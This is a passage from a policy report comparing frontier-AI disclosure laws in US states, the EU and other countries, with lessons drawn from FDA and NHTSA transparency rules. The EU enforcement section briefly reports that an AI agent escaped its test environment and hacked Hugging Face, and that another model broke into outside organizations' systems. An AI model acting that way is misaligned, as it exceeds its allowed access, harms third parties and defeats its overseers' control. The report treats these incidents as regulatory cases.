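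No court has yet tested these allegations. Public nuisance is a much older legal concept than SB 53 and doesn't depend on the statute's definition of an incident. The public could also learn more from the suit than it will from the state's anonymized report, because the suit names the company and may bring internal documents into open court.

In November the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to put SB 53 into practice. The title describes the law's strategy, in which the state trusts companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check their claims. The researchers regard SB 53 as a critical first step and think that even an imperfect law can produce evidence that helps shape later ones. They conclude that California needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate models, make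 sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

The law's effect depends largely on how much detail officials expect in frameworks and how they decide which incident reports need urgent attention. Some of the study's contributors now have a stake in those decisions. One of its writers has since moved to the Office of Emergency Services, another to Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. The study discloses these moves. Its conclusion about incidents is hard to dismiss as favoring the companies, since it would have them report more.

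### New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed on March 27, 2026, brought the law close to California's. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

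Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the third law on July 6, 2026. The table compares the three laws, using the text of the RAISE Act amendments in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation threshold | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
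| Revenue of a "large" developer | More than $500 million | Same | Same |
| Law takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Large developers must publish a framework | From January 1, 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after reasonable belief | 72 hours after reasonable belief |
| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
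| First anonymized annual report | January 2027 | January 2028 | By January 2029 |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection in the law | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The shorter deadlines help officials more than the public. In the imagined incident, the company would have to notify New York and Illinois about twelve days before it had to notify California. But New York and Illinois exempt incident reports from public-records requests, and a citizen relying on Illinois's annual report could wait until January 2029, 22 months after the discovery.

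Under New York's law, the new office can write rules and may consider additional requirements to report or publish information, including information about what happened after an incident. Officials could therefore give the public more information without new legislation. Large developers must also file a statement naming their main owners, and the office will publish a list of the companies that have filed.

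Illinois has the strictest verification rules of the three states. From 2028, every large developer must hire an outside auditor each year to judge whether it has complied with the law's rules on frameworks and public reports. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted material, but the developer can require the auditor to read it on site and take no notes. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

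The audit covers compliance rather than safety. Suppose a company's framework commits it to testing each model for help with biological weapons, but the test it uses is badly designed. An auditor could truthfully report that the company had followed its framework. The law does call for a detailed assessment of internal controls, and a good auditor might mention the problem there, but the auditor doesn't have to repeat the company's tests.

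Chamber of Progress, an industry group, called the audit rules "all liability and no standards", according to Gadget Review's *America’s Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois*, although OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. The complaint has some force, because the law requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, and there is little established practice for auditing frontier developers. My Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that Didech, a sponsor of the bill, replied that small specialist firms and the large international accounting firms could do the audits. Legislators moved the start from 2027 to 2028, which gives auditors more time to agree on methods.

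### The federal government and the state laws

Congress could replace these state laws with a single national law, but so far it has neither required disclosure nationally nor overridden the states. A proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws failed in July 2025, and a second attempt, through the annual defense bill, failed in December, according to sources cited by the Institute for Family Studies (2026).

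President Trump then signed Executive Order 14365, in which he told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so SB 53 stayed in force. However, KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) lists the order as one possible ground for challenging the state laws.

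In March 2026 the White House published its recommendations for a "minimally burdensome" federal standard that would replace state rules. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026) notes that the administration defended the plan partly by citing New York's RAISE Act. The FRONTIER Act is also pending in the House. The most important questions for the public are whether such a bill would remove the states' publication duties and whether the reports it requires would be public or go only to officials. A federal law that overrode SB 53 and required confidential reports to an agency could leave the public with less information than it has now.

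SB 53 already allows for federal rules. The Office of Emergency Services can accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of California's incident reporting if it is at least about as strict. A company that chose to follow the federal document would break California law if it then failed to do so, so even voluntary federal guidance could become binding on companies that opted into it. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If a testing agreement with CAISI barred a company from publishing something that SB 53 requires, the company could try to rely on this clause.

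In October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI regulation, proposed a federal requirement that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, writes that the proposal is meant to give the government a closer look at this work while a federal task force under Jay Clayton shapes the government's relationship with developers.

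Such a duty would fill a gap in SB 53, which requires assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use but doesn't require companies to report how much AI is speeding up their research. It would also cover companies that, unlike Anthropic with METR, never invite in an evaluator. But if the information went only to the federal government, the public would still depend on officials to release it.

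### Objections and replies

The direct cost of SB 53 should be modest for a company that already writes system cards, since the law accepts them. Audits will cost more, and New York and Illinois also charge large developers to cover the cost of running the programs. Companies may also write less, because the risk of a lawsuit over a misleading sentence gives lawyers a reason to replace specific claims with vague ones. The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith should reduce this problem. Comparing how specific system cards were before and after January 2026 would show whether it has.

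Another objection is that companies will face different rules in every state. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call the result an "emerging patchwork". But *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the three laws as "substantially harmonized" and as a national standard in practice. The Regulatory Studies Center at George Washington University expects many developers to comply with the strictest common standard wherever they operate.

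The second reading seems better for now, because the three laws define a frontier model, a catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident in nearly identical words. A company that prepares one incident report within 72 hours has therefore done most of the work of reporting under all three. But more states could pass similar laws, and each could change a definition or a deadline. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks and points to further bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

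Companies can also argue that forced disclosure violates the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Under a 1985 Supreme Court decision, *Zauderer*, a state can usually make a business disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about what it sells. Courts are much more skeptical when a law demands opinions. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that California probably could not make social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. That year the same court also objected to a rule that made online businesses assess how their services might harm children, even though those assessments went to the state and not to the public.

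Whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe is partly a judgment, unlike a fact such as its release date. The summaries of risk assessments, including those that only the state sees, therefore seem to be the part of SB 53 most vulnerable to a legal challenge. California can argue that each company sets its own thresholds and describes its own approach, so it doesn't have to adopt the state's opinion.

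xAI sued to stop AB 2013, a separate California law that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, arguing that the law would expose trade secrets and compel speech. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case went on. The ruling gives SB 53 only limited support, because it was preliminary and because a list of data sources is more factual than a risk assessment.

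I think the strongest objection to these laws is that they can produce paperwork that nobody verifies. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The first year's events support this fairly well. A nonprofit made the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, and the attorney general opened his investigation after incidents that SB 53 didn't cover.

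Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* argues that the state gets a continuous flow of information instead of a single filing, because companies must update their frameworks every year and report on internal use every quarter. Officials could compare one quarter's summary with the next and ask about changes. But if nobody can inspect the evidence behind the summaries, a company could repeat the same mistake in every one.

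In California, Governor Newsom has signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organizations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. On November 18, 2026, his administration recommended going further. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set minimum standards itself, require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and expand incident reporting. It would also gain the power to order an emergency shutdown and to limit the use of AI to design its successors.

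These recommendations would address the objection about verification more directly than anything in the current laws. If California adopted them, its law would no longer closely match those of New York and Illinois, at least until those states followed, which would considerably strengthen the complaint about a patchwork.

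## Disclosure rules and practice outside the United States

The same few companies sell frontier models around the world, so a law in one place can make them publish facts that people everywhere can read. The European Union has the most extensive disclosure rules. Its AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, requires developers to disclose a lot of information, but mostly to officials and business customers.

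### Who gets what under the AI Act

The Act's rules for "general-purpose" models cover many more models than SB 53 does. The European Commission, the EU's executive, generally counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, images or video. Developers have extra duties if a model has "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has taken more than 10^25 operations. That is a tenth of California's threshold, and the Act sets no minimum revenue for developers. Meta's Llama 3.1, which took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, is above the EU's systemic-risk threshold but below California's threshold.

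The EU AI Act requires each developer to publish one document, which the official text in the European Commission's *Article 53* describes as a "sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training." Developers must use a template from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The requirement also covers open-weight models. The Act doesn't require developers to publish any test results.

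Companies that build products on a model are entitled to more information than the public. The developer must give them enough documentation to understand what the model can and can't do. An annex to the Act lists the minimum contents, including the model's architecture and number of parameters, neither of which Anthropic disclosed to the public for Claude Mythos 5. But the duty is subject to the protection of trade secrets, so a small software company may have trouble getting everything on the list.

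The EU's AI Office can get the most information about a model. Developers must give it, on request, technical documentation of how they trained and tested the model, including the results. Developers of free and open-source models don't have to prepare documentation for officials or business customers unless the model has systemic risk. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists the extra duties for models with systemic risk, which include notifying the Commission, assessing and reducing risks, and reporting incidents. Officials must keep the information they receive confidential.

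The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish information about their training data but not summaries of their risk assessments. California's SB 53 does nearly the opposite, requiring large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments but nothing about training data.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act leaves many details open, so independent experts wrote a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following the code. The European Commission lists 21 full signatories in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta and the big Chinese developers are not on the list. They still have to obey the Act, but must show in some other way that they do.

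The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Signatories give the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model. They must also publish summaries, including a high-level description of the risk assessment and the safeguards, but only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They can remove anything that would weaken the safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. If a model is about as safe as one that they or others have already assessed, they may not have to publish a summary of its report.

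This condition, which SB 53 lacks, makes the promise hard for outsiders to enforce. A company can decide that publication isn't necessary, and a critic would need to see the unpublished report to show otherwise. The full evaluations, the model's architecture and the reasons for key safety decisions stay with the company unless the AI Office asks for them.

Signatories also have to report serious incidents to the AI Office much faster than in California:

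| What the model contributed to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

The deadline for reporting is counted from when the company learns that its model was involved. California's law wouldn't cover the break-in imagined in the last section by itself, but a signatory to the Code that discovered it on March 1 would probably have to report it by March 6, identifying the victim and describing the chain of events and the company's response. A later report would have to analyze the cause. The Code doesn't require anyone to publish these reports.

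### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on developers began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrective measures and restrict a model's sale. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

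The Commission may find it harder to use these powers than to threaten to use them. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began.

A later set of amendments, the AI Omnibus, delayed other parts of the Act. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the rules for "high-risk" AI systems will now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Enforcement against developers of general-purpose models went ahead on schedule, although models on the market before August 2025 don't need a training summary until August 2027.

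The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told Euractiv that some of the most advanced developers had to explain how they stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* adds that more than 30 companies got questions about copyright. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it.

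Virkkunen didn't name the companies, but the public learned some of the names from reporters. *KI-Angriffe* (2026), an October 9 story in the German newspaper Rhein-Zeitung, reports on the Commission's demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. The demands concern two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model got into the systems of three outside organizations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Euronews report that both companies had already sent documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found them insufficient.

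It isn't clear that the Act covers these incidents. It exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers say this exemption covers the companies' internal tests. But Article 55, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, requires developers to assess systemic risks that may stem from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale. The Code also calls for reports of incidents from a model's entire life cycle. If the lawyers are right, European officials could have almost as little right to information about unreleased models as the public does.

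Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face hack from a company's blog post (quoted in 高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Euractiv has reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the hack under the Act, so officials may have had more information than the blog post, which was most of what the public had. Europeans can ask the Commission for documents under a 2001 regulation, but the Commission can refuse in order to protect a company's commercial interests or the Commission's own investigations, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

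### What OpenAI disclosed about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows what the public part of the law produces. It is seven pages long and carries the date September 2, 2026, the day before the model went on sale in the EU. These are the main answers on the form:

| Question | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|
| How much text? | More than 10 trillion tokens, the highest option |
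| How many images? | More than 1 billion, the highest option |
| How much audio and video? | More than 1 million hours of each, the highest option |
| How recent is the data? | Some of it may date from as late as August 6, 2026 |
| Which large public datasets? | Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages |
| Any licensed data? | Neither "yes" nor "no" but "other", with a note about broad partnerships |
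| Other private datasets? | Yes, but it names none |
| Which websites did the crawler collect most from? | Categories such as patent and research repositories, legal resources and "region-specific portals" |
| Any user data? | Yes, from products such as ChatGPT and Codex, subject to users' settings |
| Any AI-generated data? | Yes, from GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and some specialized models |

Some of this is useful. A reader learns that OpenAI trained Astra partly on the output of three named older models, and that it was still collecting data less than a month before release. But a newspaper that wants to know whether Astra was trained on its articles can't find out. Under the template, large developers should list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, by amount of content, but OpenAI didn't name any.

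OpenAI states on the form that it crawled the web from about March 2013 to May 2026, although the company was founded in December 2015. It may have included older material that someone else had collected, but OpenAI doesn't explain the dates. It also ticked "yes" for training on users' interactions with its other products but "no" for interactions with Astra itself, perhaps only because nobody outside OpenAI had used Astra yet.

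The form does not cover hacking, biological weapons or whether Astra follows its instructions, so Europeans have to read about those subjects in the same system card as everyone else.

People outside Europe can also read the summaries published under the AI Act. OpenAI links to its summaries from a public help page, where it explains that it publishes them because of the Act. Europeans have more ways to use the summaries, since the Act is meant to help them enforce their rights under EU copyright and data protection law. Anyone can send the AI Office a complaint. Only officials in Brussels can read the confidential reports.

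Like Europe, California requires summaries of training data, under its law AB 2013. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) calls that law "modest on its face". The European template at least makes companies answer the same questions in the same order. In its own *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, by contrast, Google DeepMind describes the first stage of training in a single sentence about a "large-scale, diverse collection of data".

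### Did the threat of fines work?

The EU's one-year delay in enforcement was an unintended test of whether developers would comply without the threat of penalties. From August 2025, the law required a public summary of training content for each new model, but the Commission could not yet penalize developers that ignored the rule. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that an exhaustive search had found only five summaries by January 12, 2026. None came from a major developer, although several major developers had released new models.

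| Date in 2026 | Summaries found | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| January 12 | 5 | Blankvoort and colleagues |
| August 7 | 39 | AI Accountability Lab |
| Early December | 80 | AI Accountability Lab |

The August count comes from *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) by AI Accountability Lab, a Dublin research group where two of the January study's authors work. The December count comes from the group's public tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*. Some of the increase must come from new models and from the group getting better at finding summaries, which companies post in many different places. But the timing is hard to explain without the fines. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is marked as the first version and dated July 30, three days before enforcement began and more than seven months after the model's release.

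Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* describes the companies' earlier silence as a "game of chicken", in which each waited for another to publish first. Maynard's *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* gives a more innocent explanation, that many models predate August 2025 and have until 2027 to publish. That is true of many models, but GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were released after August 2025.

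The fines have done less to improve the quality of the summaries. The AI Accountability Lab grades each summary for transparency and usefulness, using 242 checks. GPT-6 Astra got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 got a C and a D+. The best grades went to small developers with open models, such as the French company Pleias, which got an A+ for both. The group also lists 46 models that seem to need a summary but don't have one. Four are versions of IBM's Granite, even though IBM came first in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The list is preliminary, and a company might argue that a summary for one model also covers related models. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), for instance, covers the whole Gemini 3 Pro family.

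Part of the problem is the template, which the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes as a "common minimal baseline." As Maynard points out, Gemini 3 Pro and SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, both fall under the option for more than 10 trillion tokens. A developer that licensed one small dataset ticks the same box as one that licensed nearly everything, and nobody audits the answers. The Commission could fix the problem with sizes by adding a few more options, which would reveal little to competitors.

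Better answers to the same questions might still not be enough. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that lists of a dataset's contents don't reveal the practices and standards that shaped it. For example, OpenAI says several times in its summary that it filtered Astra's data for "quality", but it doesn't define quality or describe what the filters removed. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, similarly argues that developers make safety decisions, such as what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, without having to disclose them as decisions. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy of these choices so that officials can compare companies without telling the companies what to choose.

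### Britain publishes some results without a law

The United Kingdom has no law on frontier models. Developers give AISI access voluntarily, and no statute specifies what AISI must publish. AISI has still published results for a named, closed American model. CAISI has published such results only in comparisons with Chinese models.

In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had solved 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking puzzles. AISI also gave the model ten attempts at a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, the same test it later gave Kimi K3. Mythos Preview completed the attack three times and averaged 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI cautioned that the simulated network had no active defenders and that setting off alarms carried no penalty, so the test couldn't show whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a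 well-defended target.

This gave the public an independent check on one of Anthropic's most important claims within days of the announcement. But the report covered only hacking, with no results on biological weapons or on how well the safeguards worked. It also didn't include the tasks or full transcripts, so outsiders couldn't repeat the tests.

Because the arrangement is voluntary, AISI could publish less next year without breaking any rule. Developers could also give it less time with each model, especially if they agree to the reported American request that US agencies test first.

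### Japan, South Korea and China

Japan's AI law, in full effect since September 2025, is mainly meant to promote the technology. Companies have a duty to cooperate with government policy, and officials can investigate harmful uses of AI and give advice. The law has no fines and doesn't require developers to publish test results. Japan relies on guidelines and companies' concern for their reputations.

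South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. If a system was trained with at least 10^26 operations and meets other criteria, its developer must assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Companies must give the public much simpler information, by telling users when a product relies on generative AI and labeling its output.

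The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A company that failed to submit its safety results could be fined only if it then defied an order to submit them. For a company the size of Google, the consequences of ignoring the law would be mostly political.

Since August 2023, China has required any company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public to carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities if its service could influence public opinion or mobilize people, which covers most chatbots. The Cyberspace Administration of China and its local offices publish lists of the services that have completed the process. China also has a public register of algorithms, with short descriptions of what each one is for and how it works.

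The Chinese standard for these assessments is public and specific. A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90% of the model's answers in a sample must be acceptable. However, the list of approved services gives little more than the model's name, the company, its location and the date, so readers can't tell a model that scored 91% from one that scored 99%. The risks include a lot of political content that the government wants to suppress, so approval is weak evidence that a model won't help someone build a weapon.

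Chinese developers disclose some information for Europe that they don't have to disclose on these lists. The AI Accountability Lab has found EU training summaries from DeepSeek, ByteDance, Tencent and Minimax. The summaries have mediocre grades, with DeepSeek's among the worst, but people in China can learn from them too.

### The G7's voluntary reports

In 2023, the G7 group of rich democracies agreed on the Hiroshima Process code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization that collects economic data, runs a reporting framework for it. Companies fill in a questionnaire about how they identify risks, secure their models, handle incidents and label AI-generated content, and the OECD publishes the answers.

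Twenty organizations reported in the first round, in 2025. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, several large Japanese companies (such as NTT and Fujitsu), and a preparatory school. Meta and xAI did not take part.

The reports make it easier to compare companies' stated procedures, which some smaller firms had never described publicly before. They are much less useful for judging a particular model, because the questions are about the organization. A company can explain how it tests for dangerous abilities without giving any results. The OECD doesn't verify the answers, and there is no penalty for vague ones. The reports add little for the leading American developers, who already publish system cards.

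The table lists the main arrangements outside the United States. The EU penalties are those in the Act, because the Code is only one way to comply with it.

| Place | Recipient | Content | Legal force | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Public | Summary of training content | Binding | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU | Companies that build on the model | Capabilities, limits and technical details | Binding, with protection for trade secrets | Same |
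| EU | AI Office | Technical documentation and test results on request; serious incidents for models with systemic risk | Binding | Same |
| EU, under the Code | Public | Summaries of safety frameworks and model reports, where necessary | Voluntary way to comply with the Act | None for not signing |
| UK | Public | AISI's evaluations of some models | None | None |
| Japan | Government | Cooperation with its policies and investigations | General duty to cooperate | None |
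| South Korea | Science ministry | Results of safety measures for the largest systems | Binding | 30 million won, after defying an order |
| South Korea | Users | Notices and labels for generative AI | Binding | 30 million won |
| China | Cyberspace authorities | Security assessments and algorithm filings | Binding | Suspension of the service, and fines under other laws |
| China | Public | Lists of approved services and registered algorithms | Published by the authorities | Not applicable |
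| G7 | Public, through the OECD | Answers to a questionnaire about company practices | Voluntary | None |

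## What other industries must publish, and whether it works

Disclosure rules for frontier models are too new for researchers to know whether they make anyone safer. Other industries have published test results, accident reports and grades for decades, and researchers have measured some of the effects. Drug regulation is the closest match to government reviews of AI models, because a public agency examines a private company's product and publishes much of what it found.

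### What the FDA publishes about drugs

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must first convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and works. Before each trial, the company tells the agency which outcome it will measure and how it will analyze the data. Afterwards it must report the result for that outcome and supply the raw data, which FDA statisticians reanalyze. This makes it hard to hide a failed trial from the agency, or to switch to a more favorable outcome after seeing the results.

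When the FDA approves a drug, it publishes an approval package that includes the reviews by its doctors, statisticians and chemists. If the drug has a new active ingredient, a 2007 law requires the agency to publish the package within 30 days. A summary, which must note any disagreements among the reviewers, is normally due within 48 hours of approval. The agency removes trade secrets, such as manufacturing details, and confidential commercial information, but keeps the main trial results. Anyone can therefore read a government statistician's opinion of a company's evidence, which is rarely possible for a closed American AI model.

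*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews et al., 2008) used these FDA reviews to check the medical journals. It compared the FDA's verdict on each of 74 trials, covering 12 antidepressants and 12,564 patients, with the published article, if there was one. For the eight older drugs, it relied on paper copies of the reviews that colleagues had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act.

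| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published accurately | Published as positive anyway | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | Not applicable | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

A doctor who read every article would have counted 48 positive trials out of 51, or 94%. In the FDA's files, 38 out of 74 trials were positive, or 51%. Eleven articles presented a questionable or negative trial as positive by highlighting a result other than the planned outcome, and nine of them left out the planned outcome.

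The drugs also looked stronger in the journals than in the FDA's data. Turner and his colleagues measured effect size, which is the difference between the average scores of patients on the drug and on a placebo, divided by the standard deviation of patients' scores. It was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data. If scores follow a bell curve, 0.31 means that the average patient on the drug did better than about 62% of patients on the placebo, and 0.41 means about 66%. The drugs worked on average, but less well than doctors had reason to believe. The researchers couldn't tell whether companies had held back the bad results or journals had rejected them.

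An AI developer can similarly run many tests and describe the most flattering ones in its system card. No American law makes it register its tests in advance. Publishing a government's own test results would help, but publishing a list of the tests a developer had planned would make it easier to see which results were missing.

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the study with 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Of the 15 trials that the FDA didn't judge positive, journals reported seven (47%) accurately, compared with 11% for the older drugs. Six were never published, and the other two appeared only in a combined article that highlighted a positive result. Overall, the published results overstated the effect size by 0.05, compared with 0.10 for the older drugs.

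In the meantime, leading journals had begun refusing to publish trials that weren't registered in advance (2005), and Congress had required sponsors to register many trials and post their results (2007). These rules probably helped. But antidepressant makers had also faced lawsuits and a lot of bad publicity, so they might have improved anyway, and 15 trials is a small sample.

Many sponsors of clinical trials don't post results as the law requires. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre reported in *The Lancet* in 2020 that, of 4,209 trials with results due on the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov, 41% had met the one-year deadline and only 64% had posted results at all. The government could have fined the others, but a 2022 follow-up by Turner and colleagues estimated that it had left more than $5 billion in fines uncollected. Fines seem to work when companies expect to pay them,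 as with AI developers' training summaries in Europe.

### Rejection letters

Approval packages cover only drugs that succeed. When the FDA turns down an application, it sends the company a complete response letter listing the problems. The agency traditionally kept these letters confidential unless the drug was later approved, which left companies free to describe a rejection as they liked.

In 2015, FDA researchers compared 61 letters with the companies' press releases. According to Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*, the press releases mentioned 93 of the 687 reasons in the letters, or 14%. Seven letters reported a higher death rate among patients who got the drug, and only one company's press release mentioned it. FDA's *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026) cites this research as a reason to publish the letters.

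The FDA started publishing complete response letters in July 2025, with a batch of more than 200. All of them concerned drugs that later won approval, and most were already public (Eglovitch, 2025, *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort*). In September the agency released 89 more, this time on pending or withdrawn applications, and promised to publish new letters promptly. It stopped in April 2026 after a law firm filed a petition for an unnamed drug company. Fierce Biotech's *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters after transparency policy paused* (2026) reported that the agency released another batch on July 10, days after confirming the pause. By November 12 it appeared to have stopped again, according to Liu's *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (2026).

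Some of the objections resemble those in the debate over AI reviews. The petition asked the FDA to give companies more say in the process and to remove all confidential information. Mondaq's *Transparency so radical it overlooks law and tradition* argues that the agency's own regulations bar it from revealing even that an unapproved application exists. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, said the agency didn't publish the letters in his time because redacting them would have taken too many people. That problem would be worse for CAISI, which has a small budget.

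The FDA has proposed a rule that would give the policy a stronger legal basis, and in April 2026 its commissioner, Marty Makary, who has since left, asked Congress for explicit authority. Congress requires the FDA to publish the approval packages, and it has continued to do so under many commissioners, but it stopped publishing the letters within months of one company's complaint. As with the letters, no law requires CAISI to publish its reports on AI models.

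### Crash reports from automated cars

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes involving self-driving cars, as well as serious crashes involving cars with driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a person supervises. A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. Anyone can download the data, which names the company and the vehicle. By contrast, the public will see only anonymized totals of the AI incidents that companies report to California, New York and Illinois.

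NHTSA relaxed the order in June 2025. Companies now have five days instead of one to report a serious crash, as Mayer Brown (2025) explains. They no longer have to report a crash that another company has already reported, according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025). If a car with driver assistance needs towing but nobody is hurt and no airbag goes off, they generally don't have to report that crash either. Consumer Reports welcomed the program's survival but said the changes did little about companies that underreport (*Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, 2025).

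A company can also ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the version of the driving system, whether the car was in conditions the system was designed for, and the written description of the crash. Readers would often need these to judge whether the system was at fault. In 2025 Tesla withheld the descriptions of its robotaxi crashes, while its competitor Waymo did not withhold its own.

Companies may also omit facts from their reports to officials. In October 2023, a car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA didn't mention the dragging, and the company later paid a $1.5 million civil penalty and a $500,000 criminal fine. Cruise had little chance of hiding the facts for long, because the crash happened on a city street and the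 robotaxi's cameras recorded it. But if an AI agent misbehaves inside its developer's network, only the developer may be able to see the evidence.

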